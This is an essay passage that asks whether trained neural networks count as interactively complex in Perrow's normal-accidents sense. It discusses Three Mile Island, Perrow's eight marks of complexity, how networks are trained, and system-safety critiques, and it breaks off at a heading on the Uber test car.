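# Are Trained Neural Networks Interactively Complex in Perrow's Sense?

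## Perrow's concept and the trained network

Interactive complexity is a term from the study of industrial accidents. The American sociologist Charles Perrow introduced it in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999) to describe technical systems whose parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot follow at the time. His main examples were nuclear power stations and chemical plants. Perrow argued that if such a system also leaves little room for recovery once something goes wrong, it will eventually have an accident that no amount of care could have prevented. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the character of the system, though they may be rare.

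A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Chatbots, image generators and translation services run on such networks. A network's engineers can usually say what it does well and badly, but can seldom explain in detail how it produces its results. Some writers consider this a clear case of interactive complexity. Others reply that a network is only one component of the kind of system Perrow wrote about, or that something can be hard to understand even if its parts don't interact as he described. Much of the disagreement is about what Perrow's term covers.

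### Three Mile Island

Perrow came to the idea through the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor overheated in March 1979. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He published his own account as *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and expanded it in the book.

The reactor had two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit carried heat from the core to a heat exchanger, where water in the secondary circuit turned to steam and drove the turbine. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a course handout from Ohio University that follows the book closely, lists four failures, all within the first thirteen seconds. First, the pumps of the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal in the unit that purifies that circuit's water and had set off a false signal.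 Second, emergency pumps started, but their water was blocked by two valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier and forgotten to reopen. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that might have shown that the valves were closed. Third, because the secondary circuit was no longer removing heat, pressure in the primary circuit rose until a relief valve opened, as it should have, but the valve then stuck open. Fourth, an indicator in the control room showed the relief valve as closed, because it registered only that a signal to close had been sent, not the valve's actual position.

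Cooling water then drained out of the primary circuit for 140 minutes. An emergency system was injecting fresh water, but the operators reduced the flow because they had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill with water. The pressuriser is a surge tank that normally holds a cushion of steam, and without that cushion a shock wave can break the pipes. Pressure in the core was low, but pressure in the pressuriser was high and climbing. No instrument measured the water level in the core, and the operators' other readings did not show that the core was running short of water.

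In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopaedia article on his theory, Perrow notes that three of the four failures had happened before and that the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff would have handled any one of them easily. Over half the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident with saving the rest. The 1981 article quotes a supervisor's testimony that they knew they were seeing something different, but "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about".

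Perrow acknowledges that much of the accident at Three Mile Island had been foreseen. An engineer named Michelson at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had described the same sequence in a memo, which the nuclear regulator had by November 1977. Two months before that, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the injection in the same way after the same kind of valve stuck. Their plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault in time. So when Perrow calls the interactions at Three Mile Island unanticipated, he cannot mean that nobody had thought of them. He replies that the warnings were useful only to someone who already knew which type of accident this was, and the operators had to decide about the injection before they could know. That seems fair for a control room, but it makes the concept relative to particular people at a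 particular time. This matters when the concept is applied to a trained network, which researchers can study for months.

### Complex and linear interactions

Perrow insisted that interactive complexity is "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". He built it up from two kinds of interaction, and a HuffPost review of the book reproduces his definitions word for word. Linear interactions are those in an expected and familiar sequence of production or maintenance, together with any that are "quite visible even if unplanned". A complex interaction follows a sequence that is unfamiliar, or one that nobody planned or expected, and is "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". Set out as a condition, an interaction is complex when

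(it is unfamiliar, *or* it is unplanned and unexpected) *and* (people cannot see it, *or* they cannot immediately understand it).

The last bracket probably applies to more than the unplanned sequences, because Perrow treats a quite visible interaction as linear even if nobody planned it. It could also be read as applying to the unplanned sequences alone.

Perrow's concept requires several conditions, and his smaller examples show that some can hold without the others. The first is that the system has components, which Perrow defines broadly. He sorts them under design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment, so a training manual or the weather can be one of the things that interact. He also ranks components by level: a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit, the secondary cooling circuit is a subsystem, and the whole plant is the system.

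The parts must also interact, so that what happens to one changes what another does. This is true of any machine that works. The trouble starts when interactions are unplanned, though Perrow also counts some that were planned. In one of his cases, service workers inside a reactor building opened a tap to get purified water for cleaning. Other valves were not yet in their proper positions, and radioactive gas came out of the tap. A designer had intended the tap and its pipework, but people used it so seldom that they had forgotten what it connected to. Perrow concludes that complex interactions "may be unintended ones, or intended but unfamiliar ones".

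Another element is invisibility. If a crane's cable fails and its load is about to drop on a boiler, Perrow counts the interaction as linear, even though nobody planned for it and the result may be terrible, because the operator can see what is going to happen and why. The final element is incomprehensibility. Perrow writes that the interactions in a normal accident are generally, though "not always", incomprehensible "for some critical period of time". An accident still counts if investigators can reconstruct the whole sequence a year later, as they did for Three Mile Island.

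Perrow also meant the distinction as a matter of degree. He says that, strictly, only interactions are complex or linear, and a system is described by how many it has of each. Even in the most complex systems, the great majority are linear. The Ohio handout gives figures of perhaps 90 per cent linear interactions in an accident-prone system and 99 per cent elsewhere. Size and sophistication have little to do with whether a system is complex in this sense. Perrow classes making fighter aircraft as linear, though it is far from simple, and universities as complex, though they use no very advanced technology. A large number of parameters is therefore not enough to show that a neural network is interactively complex.

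### The eight marks of a complex system

The definition is hard to apply directly, since it asks for a count of interactions that by their nature nobody has listed. Perrow therefore gives eight marks by which to recognise a complex system, each with its linear opposite. This is the table from his encyclopaedia article:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation |
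| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

Perrow illustrates proximity with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck on its way up the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the warmth, flowed faster, and ran along a shaft into the engine room next door, where it evaporated and a spark ignited it. The cargo and engines interacted because they were near each other, although they had no functional connection in the ship's design.

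A common-mode connection exists where one component serves several functions. The usual example is a heat exchanger that cools one subsystem and warms another. If it fails, both subsystems malfunction at once, and operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. Perrow's chapter on military systems gives a starker example. A 46-cent chip failed in the device that routed messages from the American missile-warning headquarters, and false reports of incoming missiles reached some of the command posts it served.

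Perrow's standard example of interconnected subsystems is a chemical plant that saves fuel by using the waste heat of one stage to warm another. He says a failure in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end, but in the chemical plant it might, because the stages share heat as well as product. If the heat goes to an earlier stage, the arrangement is also a feedback loop. When the later stage runs cool, the earlier one gets less heat and passes on colder material, which cools the later stage further. Perrow notes that engineers often add such connections for efficiency, so what looks like good design can make a plant more complex.

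A system has limited substitutions when nothing else can be used in place of what it requires. At Three Mile Island, ordinary water could not be used in the secondary circuit, because the water became steam that struck finely machined turbine blades and so had to be extremely pure. An incident at the Dresden 2 reactor near Chicago illustrates multiple and interacting controls. A stuck indicator made the operators think that coolant was low, so they increased the flow of water, and some of it got into the steam lines. When they then briefly opened and closed a relief valve, the water in the lines caused a shock that threw the safety valves open. Each control worked as intended, but the increased water flow had changed the effect of using the relief valve.

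The remaining two marks concern what people know. One is indirect information. Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the core, so operators had to infer the core's state from pressures and temperatures elsewhere. The other is limited understanding, which better instruments would not cure. Perrow quotes an engineer on the start-up of a reformer, a furnace-like unit in a chemical plant. The written procedure assumed that lowering the fuel pressure would lower the exit temperature. Over part of the range it did not, because there was too little air to burn all the fuel and the excess passed through unburned. An operator watching the temperature could easily misjudge how far to turn the pressure down. The plant's staff learned this only after the accident, and Perrow thought such gaps in knowledge were common in what he called transformation processes.

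Six of the marks describe how a system is put together, and the other two describe the position of the people observing it. Perrow did not separate the two kinds, presumably because they tended to occur together in the plants he studied. Whether neural networks count as interactively complex depends largely on whether the two kinds also occur together in them. A system could score high on limited understanding and low on everything else, and the table does not show how to classify such a system.

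### Accidents, failures and coupling

Perrow distinguishes interactive complexity, which is a property of the system, from the kind of accident it makes possible. System accidents, his other name for normal accidents, "involve the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Component failure accidents also involve one or more failures, but these are "linked in an anticipated sequence". For example, when a dam fails and floods the valley below, the result may be dreadful, but people can easily understand how it happened.

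Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents, even in complex systems. When Perrow wrote, American nuclear plants were filing about 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. He estimated that a tenth of these were accidents in his sense, and that 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents. His treatment of the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit shows how strictly he applied the category. The builders had added pieces of zirconium sheet at the insistence of a safety committee, but the blueprints did not show them. One piece tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow classified this as a component failure accident, even though it was unexpected and he considered the plant both complex and tightly coupled.

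He was just as strict about famous disasters. In the encyclopaedia article he says that none of Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez was a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, said the same of Fukushima and reserved the term for cases where "everyone tries very hard to play safe". In 1981 he had allowed that a normal accident might have a single source, provided it led to events that nobody anticipated, but the definition in the book requires multiple failures. Applying the theory to a neural network means choosing between these versions, because it is often unclear what would count as a failure inside a network. Interactive complexity itself does not require a failure. For example, the oil tank on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* was next to the pump room on every voyage before the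 accident.

Tight coupling is the other half of Perrow's theory. He took the term from mechanics, where he says it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in the essay *when accidents are normal*). In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and the only reserves are those the designers provided. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while some rival designs allowed fifteen or thirty. Coupling and complexity vary independently. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its surprises do little harm. If a teacher is absent, for example, someone else takes the class. Perrow's early article did not separate the two ideas, describing parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", but the book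 gives each its own axis on a chart, and only systems high on both are expected to have normal accidents. Whether a trained network is interactively complex depends only on the interaction axis, so a network might be interactively complex and never cause a normal accident if the people around it always had time to step in.

### How a network is built and trained

In 2001 Perrow named software failures among the newer sources of risk that people were only beginning to recognise. At that time, programmers wrote most software line by line, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes largely from training.

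A network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. For a language model, the numbers going in stand for a stretch of text, and those coming out give a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. In between are layers. In the simplest sort of layer each unit, or neuron, takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces anything negative with zero. For a whole layer at once this is

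a = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list coming in, W is the table of weights, b holds the constants and f is the fixed function. The results, a, are the layer's activations, and they become the x of the next layer. (Mathematicians call f nonlinear, which has nothing to do with linear interactions in Perrow's sense.) Once training is over the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations are new each time. In a chemical plant the weights would be something like the pipework, and the activations whatever is flowing through it at the moment.

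Most current language models are transformers, a design that gives the network's parts two more ways to affect each other. Some layers carry information from one position in the text to another, so the numbers for a pronoun can depend on a name fifty words earlier. Each layer also adds its results to a running list of numbers that every later layer reads, so it can directly affect layers beyond the next one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers and 175 billion weights.

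Nobody could set 175 billion weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The engineers first choose an objective, usually called a loss, which is a formula that turns a network's output into a single number for how wrong it was. For a language model the basic loss depends on the probability p that the network gave to the word that really came next, and is −log p. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. For each weight the computer then works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in whichever direction makes the loss smaller:

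w ← w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to the weight w, and η is the step size. This method is called gradient descent. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, with w at 0.5, an input of 2, and a correct answer of 3. The output is 1, so the loss, measured as squared error, is 4, and its slope is −8. With η at 0.05, the weight moves to 0.9, the output to 1.8, and the loss to 1.44. Another step takes the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52. A real training run updates all the weights together, with a fresh batch of examples at each step, over many thousands of steps. Chatbot developers then continue training with other data and other objectives, such as examples of good answers or scores for answers that people preferred. This later training changes the same weights in much the same way.

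The engineers choose the architecture (the number of layers, the width of each, which layers can take input from which, and what f does), the data, the objective, the size of the steps and when to stop. They do not choose the value of any particular weight, or the method by which the finished network gets its answers. A language model may be able to add two numbers or close a bracket that opened a page earlier, but usually nobody specified the arrangement of weights that lets it do so. The update rule adjusts weights to reduce the loss and has no term for what a weight is for. Two runs that differ only in their random starting values will normally end with different weights, even where the two networks perform about equally well.

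This makes Perrow's first element, the parts, less straightforward than it was at Three Mile Island. The relief valve there was on a drawing and had a name and a purpose that its designer could state. Engineers have a complete and exact list of a network's layers, neurons and weights, but they can learn very little from it about what any item contributes. Researchers therefore look for two other kinds of parts. Features are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, and they often share neurons with one another. Circuits are sets of connected features that carry out a computation together. Researchers find features and circuits by experiment after training, and can be wrong about where one ends and the next begins.

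Invisibility also applies differently to a network. The operators in 1979 could not read the water level in the core because no gauge existed. A network's developers can print every weight and every activation for any input, rerun the input as often as they like, and change one number to see what happens. Everything in the network is literally visible to them, so if its interactions are complex in Perrow's sense, this is most likely because people cannot understand what they see, or cannot understand it in time.

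## The view that trained networks are interactively complex

Most writers who call trained networks interactively complex start from the fact that nobody can fully explain how one works. They are extending Perrow's theory, because his chart of technologies by complexity and coupling includes neither AI nor software. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the American magazine Reason, points out this omission and would place AI systems near nuclear power plants, space missions and DNA sequencing.

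Training sets a network's weights without a plan for what each should do, and many of its neurons take part in several tasks, so a change that helps with one task may disturb another. A reactor had blueprints and an operating manual, and the people in the control room still could not understand its interactions. Nobody has blueprints for what a network has learned, so one might expect it to fit Perrow's definition better than a reactor does. The writers who hold the view each make part of this argument, though they often mix it with points about the products and organisations that use AI.

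### What its holders say about the network itself

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, the legal scholar Maas (2018) argues that emerging AI systems meet all the relevant criteria for normal accidents. He describes these systems as "complex and opaque" and neural networks as "intrinsically opaque". He says that nobody can formally prove how the networks will behave, that some have a random element, and that testers can't foresee or simulate every situation the networks will encounter. He adds that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures, because after an error it may be unclear whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data, a virus, or an input crafted to mislead the network.

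Very little of this concerns interactions between a network's parts. A random element doesn't make a system interactively complex, since even a slot machine has one. Maas's common-mode failures are also not quite the same as Perrow's common-mode connections. Maas describes failures that are hard to diagnose, and a shared component is only one possible reason for that difficulty. Most of the possible causes he lists are outside the network, and he calls the whole assemblage of sensors, algorithms and human operators prone to normal accidents, not the network alone.

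In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) more definitely attribute the complexity to the model. They define a complex system as one whose parts can interact in unexpected ways and whose feedback to operators may be indirect or ambiguous. As evidence, they cite GPT-3's size and the difficulty of controlling its output or understanding its inner workings. They write that modern systems have "unknown complexity, since we cannot directly interpret the outcome for unseen inputs".

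Size alone doesn't make a system complex in Perrow's sense. Bianchi and colleagues treat networks' odd failures under a separate heading, incompleteness, rather than as evidence of complexity. There they draw on *Loss of control* (Chan, 2021), a workshop paper that also applied Perrow's theory to AI. From it they take the point that a model may do harm in real use because it performs poorly on data unlike its training data. That can happen with any predictive tool, however simple its internal workings. So their case for complexity depends almost entirely on how hard networks are to interpret.

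They also assess complexity and coupling at different levels. They judge complexity by what happens inside a model, but say that current models are not tightly coupled because few systems chain several models together. Perrow's scheme allows an analyst to treat a network either as a system or as part of one, but the analyst must use the same level for both axes of his chart. Inside a network, each layer's output goes straight to later layers with no slack.

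Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, are more careful about this. They treat an AI as both a system with dangers of its own and a component of a larger system. They cite Perrow's remark that people could argue endlessly over where a part ends and a subsystem begins, and they advise analysts to repeat parts of the exercise with the line drawn in different places. Using their guide, an analyst rates the complexity of an AI's interactions from 1 to 5 and separately rates its observability from 0 (a complete black box) to 5 (a system whose workings anyone can trivially understand). Another entry covers the knowledge gap, which is how far the use of a technology has outpaced people's understanding of it. An analyst could therefore give a network 0 for observability and still rate its interactions as simple. The interactions being rated are also those between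 the AI and the system around it, so the paper offers less support for the view than its use of Perrow might suggest.

An episode from control engineering gives this view some support. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use adaptive controllers, which adjust their own internal coefficients while running a plant. Some worked well for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again. During the calm period, the signal from the plant varied too little for the controller to estimate its coefficients, so they drifted. The oscillation made the signal vary more, and the estimates recovered. Designers could not predict this, because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant, and operators who had not seen it before found it incomprehensible. This seems to be a good example of interactive complexity in a system that sets its own coefficients. However,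 the interaction was between the controller and the plant, and it depended on coefficients that kept changing in use, while the weights of most language models stay fixed after training.

Hendrycks makes the fullest recent case in his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He introduces Perrow's theory and says that reactors are fairly well understood compared with deep learning systems (networks with many layers). In a later chapter, he argues that these networks are complex systems. He takes the term from the study of ant colonies, economies and brains, where it means a system with striking features that arise from interactions among its parts and can't be worked out by studying the parts separately. The essay *complex systems are hard to control* similarly calls deep networks complex adaptive systems and argues that standard engineering methods do not deal with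 the control problems this creates.

Hendrycks gives the example of a network that recognises cats. Researchers have found that later layers generally respond to more elaborate shapes than earlier ones, but they usually can't divide a layer into separate neurons for ears, whiskers and paws and add up the results. Many neurons take part in detecting any one feature, and some respond to several unrelated features. Hendrycks contrasts this with a coffee machine, in which one part grinds the beans and another froths the milk. He also counts the lack of a predetermined plan in training as a sign of complexity.

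A system can be complex in this sense without being interactively complex in Perrow's. When a harvest fails, for example, the price of bread rises through the dealings of thousands of people, but the sequence is familiar. Hendrycks's summary of Perrow blurs this difference by defining complexity as a large number of interactions, whereas Perrow cared about what kind they were. Still, the shared neurons and the missing plan are facts about how a network is built, not only about how little people know of it, and they are the best evidence these writers offer that trained networks are interactively complex.

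### One network in place of several stages

Bianchi and colleagues illustrate their claim with machine translation. Early systems worked in separate steps. One step labelled each word's part of speech. Another, called lexical transfer, replaced the words with words of the other language, and a further step gave those words their proper endings. Each component needed sanity checks, which could flag a problem before it spread to the next one. Today a single network does the whole translation. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that such end-to-end models lack these checks and that their output is inscrutable.

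Suppose an old system translating "please book a room" into French labelled "book" as a noun. The transfer step would then choose *livre* (a book to read) instead of *réserver*. An engineer could open the record between the steps, find the wrong label and see how it led to the wrong word. If a modern network made the same mistake, the engineer would have only lists of activations to look through, with no such label among them. Bianchi and colleagues mention a system that translated "good morning" as "attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble. They don't trace how the error arose, so it's unclear whether several parts interacted or the network had learned one bad association.

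The example supports their view in one respect, since people can see less of what happens between input and output. But replacing several components with one removed the designed interfaces along with the checks. Unplanned interactions are likely at interfaces, because the components that meet there are often built by different people with different assumptions. Checks can also add complexity. Maas, following Perrow, warns that safety features add interacting parts, which may fail quietly or react in ways nobody anticipated. By that argument, removing the checks could have made the translation system less interactively complex.

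The checks mainly stopped errors from spreading, and Bianchi and colleagues describe the spread of errors from part to part as coupling. Their example therefore shows that translation systems became harder to inspect, and perhaps more tightly coupled. To show that interactions also became more complex, someone would have to find the parts inside the new network and compare their interactions with those of the old steps.

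### Perrow's eight marks inside a network

None of these writers checks a neural network against Perrow's full list of marks of interactive complexity. The table does this for a trained transformer and includes only what is inside the network. A counterpart is clear if it matches Perrow's description without much adjustment, and strained if it needs a looser reading.

| Perrow's mark | Counterpart | Reasoning |
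|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Strained | The network computes the same thing wherever the computer stores its weights, so physical nearness has no effect. Features that share neurons are close together only in a figurative sense. |
| Common-mode connections | Clear | A neuron that responds to several unrelated features serves several functions, and every later layer reads the same running list of numbers. |
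| Interconnected subsystems | Clear | Layers pass information to the next layer and also directly to layers further on, so a change early in the network can reach almost any later part. |
| Limited substitutions | Strained | A layer from another training run would not normally fit. But if Hendrycks is right that networks share out their functions with parts to spare, others can often cover for a missing neuron. |
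| Feedback loops | None in a single pass | Information moves from earlier layers to later ones and never back. A loop appears when a language model writes, because each word it produces joins the input for the next. |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Strained | Nobody operates valves inside a running network. The nearest equivalent is further training, where an adjustment for one purpose changes weights that also serve others. |
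| Indirect information | Strained | Developers can read every activation directly, which the operators at Three Mile Island could not do with the water level. They still have to infer what the activations represent. |
| Limited understanding | Clear | Developers can't yet explain most of what a large network does, and everyone who holds the view agrees on this. |

Perrow never said how many marks a system needs, so counting them in the table can't settle the question. The table does support a stronger case than the one the view's holders make, because two of the clear counterparts concern the network's structure. Common-mode connections look especially promising if networks store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition.

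The two structural marks, however, show only that one part of a network could affect another, which the architecture guarantees before training begins. When a chemical plant's designers add a heat exchanger shared by otherwise separate stages, an analyst can use that connection to predict where trouble may occur. In a network, almost everything connects to almost everything else, and which connections matter depends on the weights. Some may be so weak that the parts they join hardly affect each other.

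The missing feedback loops count more heavily against the view on some readings of Perrow than on others. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the theory as a claim about systems that are complex enough and have enough feedback loops. A single pass through a transformer has none. Hendrycks lists feedback among the hallmarks that networks share with other complex systems, but his examples are programs that improve by playing against themselves, or that act on an environment which then acts on them. In both cases the loop runs through something outside the network's layers.

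### From opacity to complexity

Maas and Bianchi and colleagues both rely chiefly on limited understanding as a mark of interactive complexity, and treat it as close to sufficient. Maas defines complex systems as having many interlocking parts, "'black-boxed' processing units, or hidden interactions". Because of the "or", a system that contains a black box counts as complex, whatever goes on inside the box. Bianchi and colleagues instead infer complexity, of an unknown amount, from outputs that people can't interpret.

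Perrow lists limited understanding among the features of interactively complex systems, which gives some support to people who call networks complex because they can't understand them. In the plants he studied, limited understanding was also a fairly reliable sign of interactive complexity. Engineers had designed each valve and pump and knew what it did, so when a whole plant confused them, an unexpected interaction was a likely reason. But his definition also requires an unfamiliar or unplanned interaction behind the confusion, and failing to understand a network shows at most that something about it is incomprehensible.

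It is easy to think of opaque systems with no complex interactions. Imagine a table with a billion entries that gives an answer for every question, with nothing to show where the answers came from. Nobody could say why a given entry reads as it does, but no entry affects any other. Or take a program that predicts whether a borrower will repay by multiplying each of a million facts by a weight and adding up the results:

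score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

No one could keep a million weights in mind, yet each fact contributes the same amount whatever the other facts are. Real networks can also confuse people for reasons unrelated to interaction. Williams and Yampolskiy report an argument by Ilyas and colleagues that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the right label but are invisible to the human eye. A part that responds to such a pattern would puzzle an observer even if it worked alone. Accidents can also surprise experts without any complex interaction, when a well-founded belief proves false. The sociologist John Downer calls these epistemic accidents.

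One could defend the inference by saying that complexity depends partly on what people understand. Hendrycks allows for this. Superconductivity, the ability of some very cold materials to carry current without resistance, once seemed complex. It became conceptually simple when physicists found that they could explain it by treating electrons as pairs, though the metals had not changed. Williams and Yampolskiy similarly call the difference between complex and linear interactions "ultimately subjective", because experience can make a complex process look linear. Perrow's concept does depend partly on the observer. But if being interactively complex only meant being hard to understand, calling a network interactively complex would not help explain why people fail to understand it, and Perrow's work on plants would give no particular reason to expect accidents from the network.

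To justify the inference properly, someone would have to show that interactions are what make networks hard to understand. That means finding parts whose effects depend on one another, which researchers can test by disturbing them. Let y₀ be the network's score for some answer when nobody interferes, y_A and y_B its scores when researchers disable part A or part B, and y_AB its score when they disable both. The interaction between the parts is then

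I = y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀

Suppose the score is normally 10, falls to 8 when part A is disabled, and falls to 7 when part B is disabled. If the two effects simply added up, disabling both parts would leave 5, and the interaction term I would be zero. If disabling both leaves 1 instead, I is −4, and the two parts interact.

Finding such interactions would not be enough to show that a network is interactively complex, because they are common even in simple systems. Removing a lamp's bulb puts out the light, and so does cutting its wire, but doing both makes the room no darker than doing one. The bulb and the wire interact by this measure, though nobody finds that surprising. Researchers would first need to write down, from their best account of the network, which parts should affect which and by how much. They would then need to find substantial interactions missing from that account. Those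 interactions would also have to cause the behaviour that people can't explain, and be too hard for whoever relies on the network to work out in the time available. That might be minutes for a company that runs a chatbot, or a year for a research group.

If researchers could train two networks to do a task about equally well, one with far fewer interactions between its parts, they could also test the inference by comparing how hard people found each network to explain. If the one with fewer interactions were just as hard to explain, the opacity of the other would be poor evidence that it was interactively complex.

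## The view that a network is one component of a larger system

Perrow studied power stations, chemical plants and ships, including the people who ran them and the firms that employed those people. A neural network is usually part of a similar system, such as a car with a driver or a hospital with its staff. Many safety engineers therefore think it is a mistake to look for interactive complexity among a network's neurons. They treat the network as one component and its wrong output as one failure among others. If the wrong output leads to harm in a way that people could have foreseen, they call the result a component failure accident. If the harm is more surprising, they look for the explanation in how the network, the other equipment and the staff affected one another.

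### Perrow's levels and sources of failure

Perrow divided systems into four levels: part, unit, subsystem and system. He called an event an incident if the damage stayed within a part or a unit, and an accident only if it disrupted a subsystem or the whole system. In a self-driving car, a network that labels objects in camera images would be a unit of the perception subsystem. The system would be the car, whoever supervises it, and perhaps the company's test programme. A wrong label is then at most an incident until something else in the car acts on it.

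A network also fits several categories in Perrow's list of where failures arise (design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment). The trained network is most naturally equipment, but its training objective is a design decision, its training data are something like supplies, and a company's standing instructions to its chatbot resemble procedures. A network that takes over an employee's job also fills a role that Perrow would have assigned to an operator.

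According to the extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, Perrow thought that even the most linear system has one source of complex interactions, the environment, because it acts on many parts at once. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a crash that may be an example. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. If so, the same light caused both the vision system and the person who was supposed to back it up to miss the lorry. Testing the vision system alone could have shown that it missed white lorries, but not that the driver would miss them too.

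Being a component evidently doesn't make a thing simple in Perrow's sense. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, John Downer (2010) rates an aircraft's autopilot, itself a component, as much more complex than an assembly line. Another of Downer's examples seems to favour the component view. A sheet of advanced composite laminate, a material made of bonded layers, counts as simple even though it may be very sophisticated, because Perrow's scheme classifies things by how many elements interact and in what manner. A network might be like the laminate, a product of great technical effort that a designer installs as one piece, but the comparison works only if a network has few interacting elements, which is disputed.

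Perrow's theory is not limited to organisations, so networks can't be excluded on that ground either. Downer says it applies equally "with or without a social component", and he quotes Perrow's claim that its originality lay in looking at the properties of systems rather than the errors of owners, designers and operators. A system with no crew inside it could therefore still be interactively complex. The view is then only a claim about where the interactions that matter for accidents occur.

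### What safety engineers analyse

The best-developed form of that claim comes from system safety, a branch of engineering whose leading figure is Nancy Leveson of MIT. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators, and study how people and machines keep that system within safe limits.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that Perrow defined complexity and coupling vaguely and classified each industry as a whole, as if every nuclear plant had the same design. They quote a footnote in which he admits that he may have inferred some systems' complexity from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. They also object that redundancy was the only safety measure he seriously considered, although engineers can often remove a hazard or separate the parts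 of a system. In air traffic control, for example, designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes.

Some of this criticism is unfair. Leveson and colleagues cite as evidence against Perrow that nuclear weapons have never gone off by accident and that airliners seldom crash, but he said himself that system accidents are rare even where he expects them. Their objection to his classification is sound, though, and it applies to networks. "Neural networks" is a far broader category than "nuclear plants", and a single verdict on all of them would repeat Perrow's mistake. Leveson and colleagues want analysts to examine the design features of each system. They add that engineers usually control how complex a design is. Engineers have much more of this control over the equipment around a network,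 which they can redesign directly, than over its weights, so they have a practical reason to concentrate on that equipment.

System-safety engineers also reject the assumption that an accident requires a failure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes that components in working order can interact in unsafe ways. The Tesla crash is an example, because investigators found that the car's vision system had not been designed to identify a crossing lorry. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, in which an American healthcare model selected patients for extra care by using their medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because much less was spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs, though it may have predicted costs well. So even on this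 view, a harmful output is not always a component failure. Whether a part that nobody specified can fail at all is a separate question.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores, resistance to disturbed inputs and "alignment" (how far a model behaves as its developers want) are all properties of a component, which may be necessary for safety but can't establish it. Their example is a subsystem of the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, but the version in the new aircraft had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. The same objection applies to a network's test scores when a company moves the network from one product to another.

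Dobbe recommends that engineers instead analyse a process model, which treats the AI as a controller of some process. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a means of affecting the process, a way of observing its state, and a model of how it behaves. One of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts crime. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and make more arrests there, and the arrests become data for training the next model. Feedback loops are on Perrow's list of marks of interactive complexity, and this one exists even if the model has no loop inside it, so someone who examined only the model would not find it.

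In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply Leveson's method of hazard analysis to AI. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, diagrams who or what controls what, and then looks for potentially unsafe control actions and their possible causes. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI can appear twice in such a diagram, as the controller of a process and as a process that people are trying to control. They stress that the system could reach a dangerous state even if each AI operates exactly as its developers trained it.

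The inside of the network is still relevant under this method. Dobbe says that a human controller should also have a model of how the AI behaves, so the larger system lacks something it needs if supervisors cannot predict the network. But they might form a good enough model from long experience of the network's outputs, without understanding any of its circuits.

### The Uber test car

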